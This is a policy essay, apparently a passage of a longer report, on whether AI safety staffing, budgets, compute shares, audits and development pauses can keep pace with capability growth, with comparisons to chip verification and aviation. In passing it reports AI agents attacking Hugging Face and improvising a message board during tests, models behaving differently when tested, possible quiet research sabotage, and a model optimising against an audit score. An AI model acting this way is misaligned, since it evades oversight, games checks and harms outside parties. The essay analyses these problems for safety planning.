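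If attackers do gain more per dollar, defenders can still come out ahead by spending more or starting earlier. A company can search its own software for flaws before release, while most attackers have to wait until it is released.

### Will safety get its share in time?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and one in which it makes AI safer. He argues in *AI for AI safety* that disaster is likely if safety work can't benefit from AI labour to a comparable degree, at least when the safety problems are hard and nobody greatly slows capability work.

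Safety work could grow quickly even with a small share of AI labour. If total AI labour grew twentyfold a year and safety's share of it halved every year, AI labour for safety would still grow tenfold a year. If AI could do all of the safety work, coverage would then hold steady up to a workload exponent of about 1.1. A falling share of AI labour limits growth less than a fixed share of the work that only humans can do, which eventually stops growth altogether.

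A late start is a bigger disadvantage. If AI labour grows twentyfold a year, it doubles about every 12 weeks. A safety team that starts using it a year after the capability teams has only a twentieth as much at any given time, if their needs and budgets are otherwise the same.

Carlsmith hopes to use what he calls a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet capable of disempowering humanity. A summary of *AI for AI safety* lists three practical worries about this plan: the abilities that safety work needs may arrive late, the period may be too short, or companies may invest too little in safety while it lasts. More labour after the period ends would help little, because people could no longer trust the systems supplying it.

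Nobody outside the companies can see how they divide AI labour between capability and safety work. OpenAI's figures on coding agents, for example, cover all of its researchers together.

Some of the help Carlsmith has in mind may already be possible. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and asked it to reduce all ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. Sonnet could only write training data, not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used about 2,400 examples. The model trained on those examples scored 65% in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

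That is a remarkable result for two and a half days' work, but Sonnet was working to improve the audit score itself, so the score may overstate how much safer the model became. The early version had also received some training on good behaviour already. Opus was only two points ahead of Sonnet on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable successor.

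## Have other industries kept complex technology safe with a slowly growing workforce?

In the 1990s, the chip industry's own planners made a version of the resource-gap argument, warning that chips were growing more complex much faster than engineers were becoming more productive. The industry largely escaped the design crisis it expected, but it has had more trouble checking its chips. Commercial aviation has a better record. Its death rate has fallen for half a century, though much of its safety workforce grows with traffic.

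### The design productivity gap

In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), William Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, described a "design productivity crisis". Chip complexity was growing by roughly 60% a year, while chip designers' productivity was growing by about 20%. Kahng's *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* puts the growth in designers' productivity at 21%. People often quote the gap as 58% against 21%, and growth of 58% a year is equivalent to doubling about every 18 months.

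Later accounts give a smaller gap. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, reports that SEMATECH warned of complexity growing 40% a year and design productivity growing 20%. If design work grows in proportion to complexity, a new chip would need almost 18 times as many engineers after ten years on Spencer's figures, but fewer than five times as many on Foster's.

Neither happened, mainly because productivity grew faster than expected. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's shared technology plan, estimated how much each change in working methods had contributed to this growth. ITRS's *Design* (2001) measures productivity in gates, the basic logic circuits on a chip.

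| Year | Change | Rise in productivity | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | In-house software for placing and connecting circuits | 39% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who work across all stages of a design | 64% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 39% | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated design tools | 64% | 91,000 |

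Productivity rose almost 23-fold in 11 years, or 33% a year. The biggest gain came from reusing small blocks, which are circuits that engineers have already designed and tested, in new chips. Without that reuse, the other four changes would have raised productivity by only 16% a year, less than the rate Spencer considered a crisis.

Even 33% a year is well below 60%. Companies made up some of the difference by filling chips with memory, which repeats the same small circuit many times and takes little design work per transistor. Kahng cites a Japanese analysis which found that memory would cover 94% of a chip by 2014 if design effort stayed level and productivity kept growing at its current rate. He objected that such chips would not be very valuable, but the option of adding memory meant that design work did not have to grow as fast as the number of transistors. In the coverage model, this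 corresponds to a workload exponent below 1.

The savings are easy to exaggerate. According to ITRS's *Design* (2011), designing a typical chip for a portable device cost $25.7 million, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the improvements since 1993. No company would have spent $7.7 billion designing that chip, so the difference between the two figures is not money actually saved. The productivity estimates are also uncertain, since a Japanese industry group's figures for 1999 were 6 to 12 times as high as those in the table.

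### Why checking chips became the harder problem

Before a company manufactures a chip, engineers run simulations and other tests to check that the design does what it should. This step, called verification, is the part of chipmaking most like AI safety testing.

Verifying chip designs has needed many more people. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, reports in *Part 8* (2022) on its long-running survey with Wilson Research Group. From 2007 to 2022, the average peak number of design engineers on a project grew by 2.7% a year, or about 50% in total, while the number of verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year, or about 150% in total. By 2022 the two groups were about the same size, and processor projects often had five verification engineers for every designer.

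Designers spent 49% of their time on verification. If a team had equal numbers of designers and verification engineers, and the verification engineers did only verification, it would take up about three-quarters of all engineering time.

For years, this seemed to be enough. Around 2020, Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reported that designs had grown and design times had shortened while team sizes stayed roughly flat. It concluded that productivity was keeping up, "at least for now".

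First-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured chip was good enough to go into production, had long been around 30%. It was 32% in 2020, 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. The latest figure, from Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), is 5%.

Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered the survey. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that the company began recruiting participants through a sample provider instead of from industry lists in 2024, and advises caution in comparing figures from before and after the change. However, the company's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample came from industry lists. The fall from 14% to 5% is easier to trust because both surveys used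 the same approach, but the 2026 survey had an especially large number of participants working on processors and AI chips, which are hard to verify.

A failed first chip is also not necessarily dangerous, because the company finds the fault, corrects the design and manufactures the chip again. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes an executive at the design-software company Synopsys who says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four repeats. Their low success rate is partly a choice to do some of the testing on manufactured chips. More worryingly, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that more bugs in FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them, are now reaching production.

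Harry Foster, who runs the survey, warns against blaming a shortage of engineers or any other single cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that more failures now arise where separately tested parts meet. A finished product can fail under real conditions even when each circuit works correctly and the software starts up in simulation. If so, reusing tested blocks, which did the most to close the design gap, helps much less with verification. Engineers don't have to design a reused block again, but they still have to test how it behaves with the rest of the chip.

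In *Out of the Verification Crisis*, Foster (2021) argued that verification work was growing much faster than the chips themselves, and that the methods that closed the design gap would not be enough to close the verification gap. His employer sells verification tools and so benefits from this warning, but later survey results are consistent with it.

A rule of thumb repeated by Semiconductor Engineering says that verification complexity grows as the square of design complexity, which would make the workload exponent 2. That probably overestimates the work engineers actually do. If designs doubled in complexity every two years, the checking would double every year, and with staff growing by 6.2% a year, each engineer's output would have to rise by 88% a year to keep up. Foster, in *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, assumed in an illustration that the amount of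 logic engineers could verify grew by only 25% a year. Yet first-silicon success stayed fairly stable for most of two decades. Engineers presumably kept up by testing the combinations most likely to fail and leaving out the rest.

The number of projects has also grown. Matt Graham of Cadence, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, but that "no one is staffing up" to match. In the coverage model, this is a rise in k, the amount of work at a given level of capability. Many of the new projects belong to carmakers and internet companies that used to buy their chips. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says the decline in first-silicon success is especially pronounced among them.

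AI tools have not reversed the decline so far. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9% had integrated it broadly across the process. The projects might have done worse without AI.

### How flying became safer

Aviation's record is much better. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, ScienceAlert reports. That is a 39-fold reduction, or about 7% a year. Barnett told MIT News that it was "an aerial version of Moore's Law", although the risk takes about ten years to halve.

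The risk of death per boarding fell faster than traffic grew, so total deaths could fall even as many more people flew. Airlines carried roughly 300 million passengers in 1970. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2018) reports four billion for 2017, which is growth of almost 6% a year. Four billion boardings a year would mean about 11,400 deaths at the 1968–1977 risk and about 290 at the 2018–2022 risk.

The United States did even better. In the late 1990s, its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out to cut the fatality rate on scheduled flights by 80% by 2007. Barnett (2015) calculated that the risk per boarding fell by 98%, from one in 2.2 million in 1994–1996 to one in 127.2 million in 2007–2015. Two large crashes in 1996 inflated the earlier risk, and the later figure is based on very few accidents, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance alone.

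Three practices let safety work on one aircraft protect passengers on thousands of others. Before a new model carries passengers, its manufacturer must show the regulator that the design meets safety rules. The regulator's approval then covers every aircraft built to that design. Pilots and airlines report near misses as well as accidents, so other airlines can learn from a problem before it kills anyone. When investigators find a dangerous fault in one model, the regulator can order every operator of that model to fix it.

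These practices explain only part of airline safety. Barnett found that in 2008–2015 the risk per boarding was one in 20 million in the richest group of countries and one in a million in the poorest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft models, so safety depends on maintenance, training and national oversight as well as good design.

Aviation safety also takes a lot of people, and government inspectors are a small part of that workforce. Every extra airliner needs pilots and mechanics. Cockpit crews have shrunk from three people to two on most airliners, but much of the safety workforce still has to grow with traffic. Aviation is therefore weak evidence that a slowly growing workforce can keep a fast-growing technology safe.

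### When manufacturers check their own aircraft

The FAA has limited the staff it needs by letting manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX showed what can go wrong with this approach. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

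In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported that the FAA had known too little about this software, and had been too little involved, to judge Boeing's checks independently. The panel thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed engaged. It recommended a review of whether the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had enough experienced engineers. A US House committee was harsher in 2020, finding that the arrangement created conflicts of interest and that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had sometimes failed to pass on important information.

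Delegation therefore saves less labour than it seems to. A regulator can hand over routine checks, but it still needs enough experts to notice when a manufacturer has misjudged a risk, and those experts need to be told about design changes that might matter. AI companies already do most of their own testing, usually without an approval process like the FAA's. Legally required outside audits would have the same problem if the auditors had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them.

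### Would these methods work for AI?

If each AI safety worker's output grew by 33% a year, as chip designers' did in the 1990s, the break-even workload exponent in the worked example would rise from 0.09 to 0.23. The workforce would still fall behind if safety work grew only with the square root of capability, which is an exponent of 0.5.

AI developers would also find it harder to get that gain through reuse. A tested circuit stays the same when engineers copy it into a new chip, but further training can change a model's behavior in unintended ways, so old test results may no longer apply. Reuse works better for the ordinary software around a model, such as access controls, monitoring tools and isolated test environments. A well-tested standard environment might have prevented some of the trouble at OpenAI and AISI in July. But the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised came from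 the kind of unexpected interaction that testing each part separately can miss.

Aviation safety benefits from slow change. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so lessons from a near miss this year can prevent a crash ten years from now. AI developers release new models so often that a detailed report on one may be out of date before anyone acts on it. But AI companies can deliver fixes much faster. The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can update it for every customer at once. It can't update a model that people have already downloaded.

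Plane crashes are also much easier to count than AI failures. Airlines know how many people they carry and investigators examine every fatal crash, so Barnett could show that safety was improving. AI has no agreed equivalent of death risk per boarding, and some failures, such as quiet sabotage of research, may go unnoticed.

Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested, a problem that the chip and aircraft industries didn't have to solve to build their safety records. Chips and aircraft don't react to being tested, so an engineer who bends a wing until it breaks learns how much force that wing can take.

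## Could hiring, larger budgets or slower releases close the gap?

These remedies change different parts of the coverage formula, (A × R) / (k × C^b). Hiring raises R, the number of safety workers. A larger budget can raise both R and A, the output of each worker, because money also buys computing power and AI labour. Slower development makes capability, C, grow more slowly, and releasing fewer models a year reduces k, the amount of work at a given level of capability.

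A one-time increase in staff or money raises coverage, but coverage will fall again if the work keeps growing faster than the resources.

### How fast could the workforce grow?

The record of MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, gives some idea of how many newcomers the field can absorb. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it trained 446 fellows in four years, with more than 100 mentors. According to another MATS announcement, 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

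If the same share of all fellows stay, MATS adds about 89 people a year. McAleese counted 604 technical safety staff in 2025, so MATS alone could increase that workforce by about 15% a year. The true contribution is smaller because some fellows would have entered the field anyway and some existing staff leave.

The 80% figure may also be a little too high. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, about 50% to more than 80% of survey respondents worked at safety organisations, depending on the cohort, and the alumni who answer such surveys tend to be the most engaged.

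MATS has moved to three fellowships a year. If that raised its intake by half, about 134 fellows a year would stay in the field, equal to 22% of the 2025 technical workforce. But once the workforce had doubled, the same intake would add only 11%. A training programme of fixed size produces linear growth, so programmes have to keep expanding for the workforce to grow faster than that.

Expanding the safety workforce requires experienced supervisors. MATS mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, METR and Apollo Research, among others, so newcomers are often trained by people who would otherwise be testing models. Suppose a quarter of all safety staff each trained two people a year, and 80% of the trainees stayed. If nobody else left, the workforce would grow by 40% a year. If trainers needed at least three years' experience, and a quarter of those who qualified took on trainees,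 it would grow by about 22%.

Training also takes time. The MATS research programme lasts 12 weeks, and according to *Applying to MATS*, about 75% of fellows then continue for another six to 12 months. At the recent pace, the time horizon doubles two to four times while a fellow completes both stages. Fellows do useful research during that time but can't yet supervise their own team.

### Where do trained people go?

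Some people worry that safety training supplies staff to the teams that make AI more capable. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three alumni, among those who had finished before the winter of 2023–24, who described their work as AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of the two also worked on alignment. The third was helping start-ups that aimed to improve safety.

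Three people is not many, and their jobs show how hard it is to separate safety work from capability work. Someone who moves from one to the other also matters more to safety than to capability, because fewer people work on safety. When someone leaves safety, the bigger loss is probably the safety work they no longer do.

Pay makes it harder to keep staff, especially in government. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). IFP estimates that a technical employee at the American testing centre would cost about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 and overheads. It says senior researchers would need salaries above the usual federal maximum.

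People also leave for reasons other than money. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) had left. The field doesn't lose people who move to another company's safety team, but frequent departures still waste experience. If 10% of safety workers left the field each year, employers would have to recruit the equivalent of 50% of their current workforce to grow it by 40%.

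Growth of 30% to 50% a year seems achievable for a few years if money is available, though this range is a judgment rather than a measurement. McAleese's counts imply annual growth of 26% for technical staff and 40% for the whole field between 2022 and 2025, when many organisations were new. Universities, other training programmes and people moving from ordinary software work could add to the supply from MATS. A major incident could also push growth higher for a while, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

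The table applies different hiring rates to the worked example, in which capability grows eightfold a year and output per worker stays constant.

| Yearly growth in staff | Technical staff after 3 years, starting from 604 | Break-even workload exponent | Coverage after 3 years if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1,100 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 30% | 1,300 | 0.13 | 10% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 0.19 | 15% |
| 100% | 4,800 | 0.33 | 35% |
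| 183% | 13,700 | 0.50 | 100% |

If safety staff grew by 50% a year instead of 21%, coverage after three years would be nearly twice as high, but it would still have fallen to 15% of its starting level. Keeping coverage steady would take about 13,000 recruits over three years, 29 times as many people as MATS trained in four years. If the workload exponent is 0.5, hiring can't close the gap without large gains in output per worker.

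### Giving safety a fixed share

Giving safety a fixed share of spending has an advantage over a hiring plan, because safety resources grow whenever total spending does. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) states that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. If total research budgets grew that fast, safety funding would triple every year too. Coverage would not fall if the workload exponent were 0.53 or less and each dollar bought as much safety work as before.

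That last condition is doubtful. If a safety budget tripled each year while the workforce grew by 50%, spending per worker would double annually. The extra money could pay for computing power and AI agents, which would raise output per worker if they did useful safety work. Otherwise much of it would probably go to higher salaries for the same people.

Bengio and colleagues want big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They contrast this with an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Publications are a poor guide to budgets, but if safety's share of budgets were similar, raising it from 2% to a third would multiply safety spending about 17-fold. If the extra money were as productive as current spending, this would offset 2.7 years of growth in the work at b = 0.5,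 even if budgets then stopped growing.

Companies could divide computing power in the same way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a company's computing power doubles every six months, so the amount in a fixed safety share quadruples in a year. If testers needed only computing power, they could keep up as long as the exponent was no higher than 0.67, which is just below AISI's range of 0.7 to 1.0 for the tokens needed to test longer tasks. A fixed share would therefore come close to meeting testing's computing needs, and cheaper tokens could make up the difference.

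### Who gives up the computing power?

Gan models a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. A larger share for safety must come from the other two. If it comes from customers, new abilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, but by less than the cut. In the model, halving capability research's share reduces the pace by 29%.

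Slower progress also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available once the capability research is finished. So which source of extra computing power harms customers less depends on how the company divides its computing power to begin with. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to things other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that, with a division like that, taking the extra computing power from capability research harms customers less.

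In the main scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service over 18 months, and the company does more of its safety work early. Early research is more valuable because it lowers the risk at every later stage. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures are not forecasts, because the starting risks and the rate at which safety research reduces them are assumptions. Still, it seems that companies could give safety research much more computing power without slowing capability if they were willing to serve customers less.

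### What happened to OpenAI's 20%?

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. The pledge was a fixed amount, so it would not grow with the company's computing power. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, the same amount would have been about 1% of the total after four years.

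OpenAI's Superalignment team, which it set up for safety work, apparently never got the 20% of the company's computing power it was promised, according to people familiar with the team cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Quartz, relaying the same reporting, said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. In 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

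OpenAI later said the pledge was for AI safety work in general, not for that team. If so, spending elsewhere in the company could have counted towards it, and outsiders had no way to check. A company can also meet a spending target by changing what it calls safety. Gan points out that outsiders can measure computing power fairly easily but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that some safety research makes models more capable. Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a category that would be hard to audit.

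A useful pledge would therefore have to specify what total the share applies to, which work counts and who checks compliance. The 2023 pledge was vague on at least two of these.

### How much is worth spending?

Economists have tried to work out how much society should spend on reducing AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they make safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

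The best level of spending satisfies this equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the probability of extinction. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, or about 180. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, and society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

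That value of η is only a cautious starting guess. In Jones's full model, η depends on how much society is already spending. The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could eventually remove half of it. It also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

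Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations. In 33%, the right amount was zero, because the risk was very low, money did little to reduce it, or both. These results count only the lives of people alive today. Giving equal weight to one future generation of the same size raises the average to 18.4%.

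*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar answer with a separate model. It finds that even if the probabilities of catastrophe are about 1%, the bottom of the range of expert opinion, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk.

These estimates strongly suggest that society spends too little, but they don't show that the field could make use of the money. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, or more than $260 million for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count. Most of it would have to go to things like computing power, secure data centres and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, rather than to safety researchers.

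Jones's result depends on how effectively spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk instead of half, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 7.2%. Effectiveness could also depend on how fast spending grows. A tenfold increase in one year, unlike one spread over ten years, would not leave time to train supervisors.

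AI companies have little reason to spend at these levels on their own, because most of the people they would protect are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. A 1% tax on $100 billion of chip sales would raise $1 billion, almost 12 times what IFP thinks a well-equipped American testing centre needs in a year. The revenue would also grow with sales, unlike a fixed appropriation from Congress.

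### A larger American testing centre

Proposals for the American centre, CAISI, are far more modest. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. The enlarged centre would test frontier models, warn the president about urgent threats and do its own research.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis. FedScoop reports that the bill provides $20 million a year, although he thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for the larger amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. An earlier draft that he led with Representative Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great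 American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

| Proposal | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million |
| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | $100 million |
| FAS's CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

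An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $100 million would be a tenfold increase. If finished work also rose tenfold, that would offset about 2.2 years of workload growth at b = 0.5. But the draft keeps the budget at $100 million for each of its three years, so the centre would immediately start to fall behind again. Preventing that would require annual increases, which neither the draft nor IFP's estimate includes.

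IFP may also have underestimated the cost. It assumes that the centre can hire most of its test-builders early, because its tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". However, the best models outgrew both METR's enlarged set of tasks and AISI's Zero Energy network before the end of 2026. Some kinds of test may last longer, but a centre that stopped building new ones would soon learn little about the best models.

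The US government can hire technical staff quickly when it wants to. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that its cybersecurity agency, CISA, recently added more than 200 people and expects more than 400 others within months. But CISA was replacing staff lost to the government's own cuts. In September, about 250 prospective employees were also waiting for security clearances, a delay that an AI testing centre handling secret weapons information would face too.

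Facilities also take time to build. FAS wants a computing facility secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments, because some tests need a copy of the model itself. It would be small by industry standards, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but no existing data centre or AI company is thought to be that secure. FAS allows 12 to 18 months to begin construction and recruit the staff. In the worked example, capability would grow eightfold to 23-fold in that time.

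### Making capability wait

The third remedy is to match the speed of AI development to the safety work that people can finish. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, describes how this works in the safety policies that METR has helped companies write. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would need strong evidence that nobody can steal the model and that it refuses such requests. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops developing more capable models until they are.

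In the coverage model, a strict rule of this kind limits the growth of C to what A and R can support. The next table shows how fast capability could grow each year without reducing coverage if output per worker stayed constant.

| Workload exponent b | Staff grow by 21% a year | Staff grow by 50% a year | Staff grow by 140% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 times | 7.6 times | 80 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.8 times |
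| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |

The rule works at any exponent, whereas hiring or a larger budget may not. It could also slow capability growth sharply. At b = 0.5, with staff growing by 21% a year, capability could grow by only about 46% a year instead of eightfold. A developer would have a strong reason to spend more on safety, because every extra safety worker would let it increase capability faster.

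Painter has seen a mild form of this effect. He says these policies have led companies to hire and spend more on safety and security than they otherwise would, because leaders realise that unfinished safety work could delay their next model. If he is right, if-then commitments raise R as well as limiting C. His organisation helped design the policies, so he isn't neutral, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

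Delaying a release is less effective than delaying training. It gives testers more time for work they have to do in sequence, and it keeps a dangerous model away from the public. But if the company keeps training, its internal capability grows as fast as before, and the same testers soon have another model to test.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had also halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders, so part of its pause reduced safety work.

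These pauses were too short to make much difference to coverage. At b = 0.5, two weeks without any growth in capability would prevent only about a 4% rise in the work. A six-month pause would leave coverage 68% higher than without the pause, if staff numbers kept growing as usual and developers didn't make up the lost time afterwards. Short pauses are better suited to repairing a particular fault, such as poor isolation of agents during tests.

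Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stop OpenAI from developing new models, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in the version of its safety policy that took effect in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it no longer commits to pausing when it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A pause commitment with that condition is least likely to apply in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

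In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between governments. According to Gan, he wants to use the extra time for safety research. Anthropic committed only to hosting outside evaluators, which doesn't slow development by itself.

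### Would slowing down make people safer?

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. If a less careful rival then builds the most capable model, the pause could increase the overall danger. Painter says METR's original proposal for these policies made an exception for this situation. A developer could continue if it believed that the risk was already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. It would have to tell the authorities and the public why, and press the government to step in.

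The clause makes the problem explicit but could undo the whole commitment. A member of Painter's audience objected that it lets one company break its promise as soon as another does. If each company expects the others to use the clause, none has much reason to prepare for a long pause. Industry-wide agreements or laws that bind every developer would avoid this, but they would have to cover foreign developers too.

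Slowing down can also increase risk, even if everyone does it. Gan separates risk that builds up every month, because people keep using or running a dangerous model, from risk that comes with each advance in capability. Suppose the first kind adds 1 percentage point a month and the second adds 10 points in total, however long development takes. Reaching the final level in 18 months then brings 28 points of risk, and taking 24 months brings 34. The slower path is safer only if the extra six months of safety research reduce its total risk by more than about 18%. A pause in which nobody does much safety work could therefore increase the total risk.

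Slower releases would also delay benefits such as medical advances. How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk near zero has little reason to accept any delay, while someone who puts it at 10% might accept years of it.

Slower releases do little to reduce the danger from models that companies haven't released, such as the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. A rule on training or internal use would cover such models, but it needs people who can see what happens inside the company.

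### Who would do the auditing?

Demand for those people is about to rise. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted four outside teams all year, as many as OpenAI has agreed to, and each team had six people, as Apollo Research's does, the teams would need 144 evaluators in total. McAleese counted only 100 specialist testers in 2025. The other teams may be smaller, and few companies may go as far as OpenAI, so the number needed could be much lower.

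The 80 to 150 technical staff that FAS proposes for the government would bring the total to between 224 and 294, or 37% to 49% of all the technical safety staff McAleese counted. MATS could supply that many people in about three years if every fellow who stayed in the field became an evaluator, but few would start with the experience to challenge a company's own experts.

It is also unclear how strict the new audits will be. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor companies under the voluntary accord, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Without monitoring, the accord might need few auditors, because a company could satisfy it with a short annual visit.

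Illinois plans to require audits from 2028, which would create steadier demand for auditors, but Congress could still prevent that. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If Congress passed it in 2027, it might suspend the Illinois audits just as they were due to begin. While that remains possible, firms have less reason to train auditors now.

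Until more people have the necessary skills, new auditing jobs will mostly go to people from existing testing teams. An evaluator who moves from METR or AISI to a permanent post inside a company gains much better access to its models, but leaves the old team with one fewer person to build the next test.
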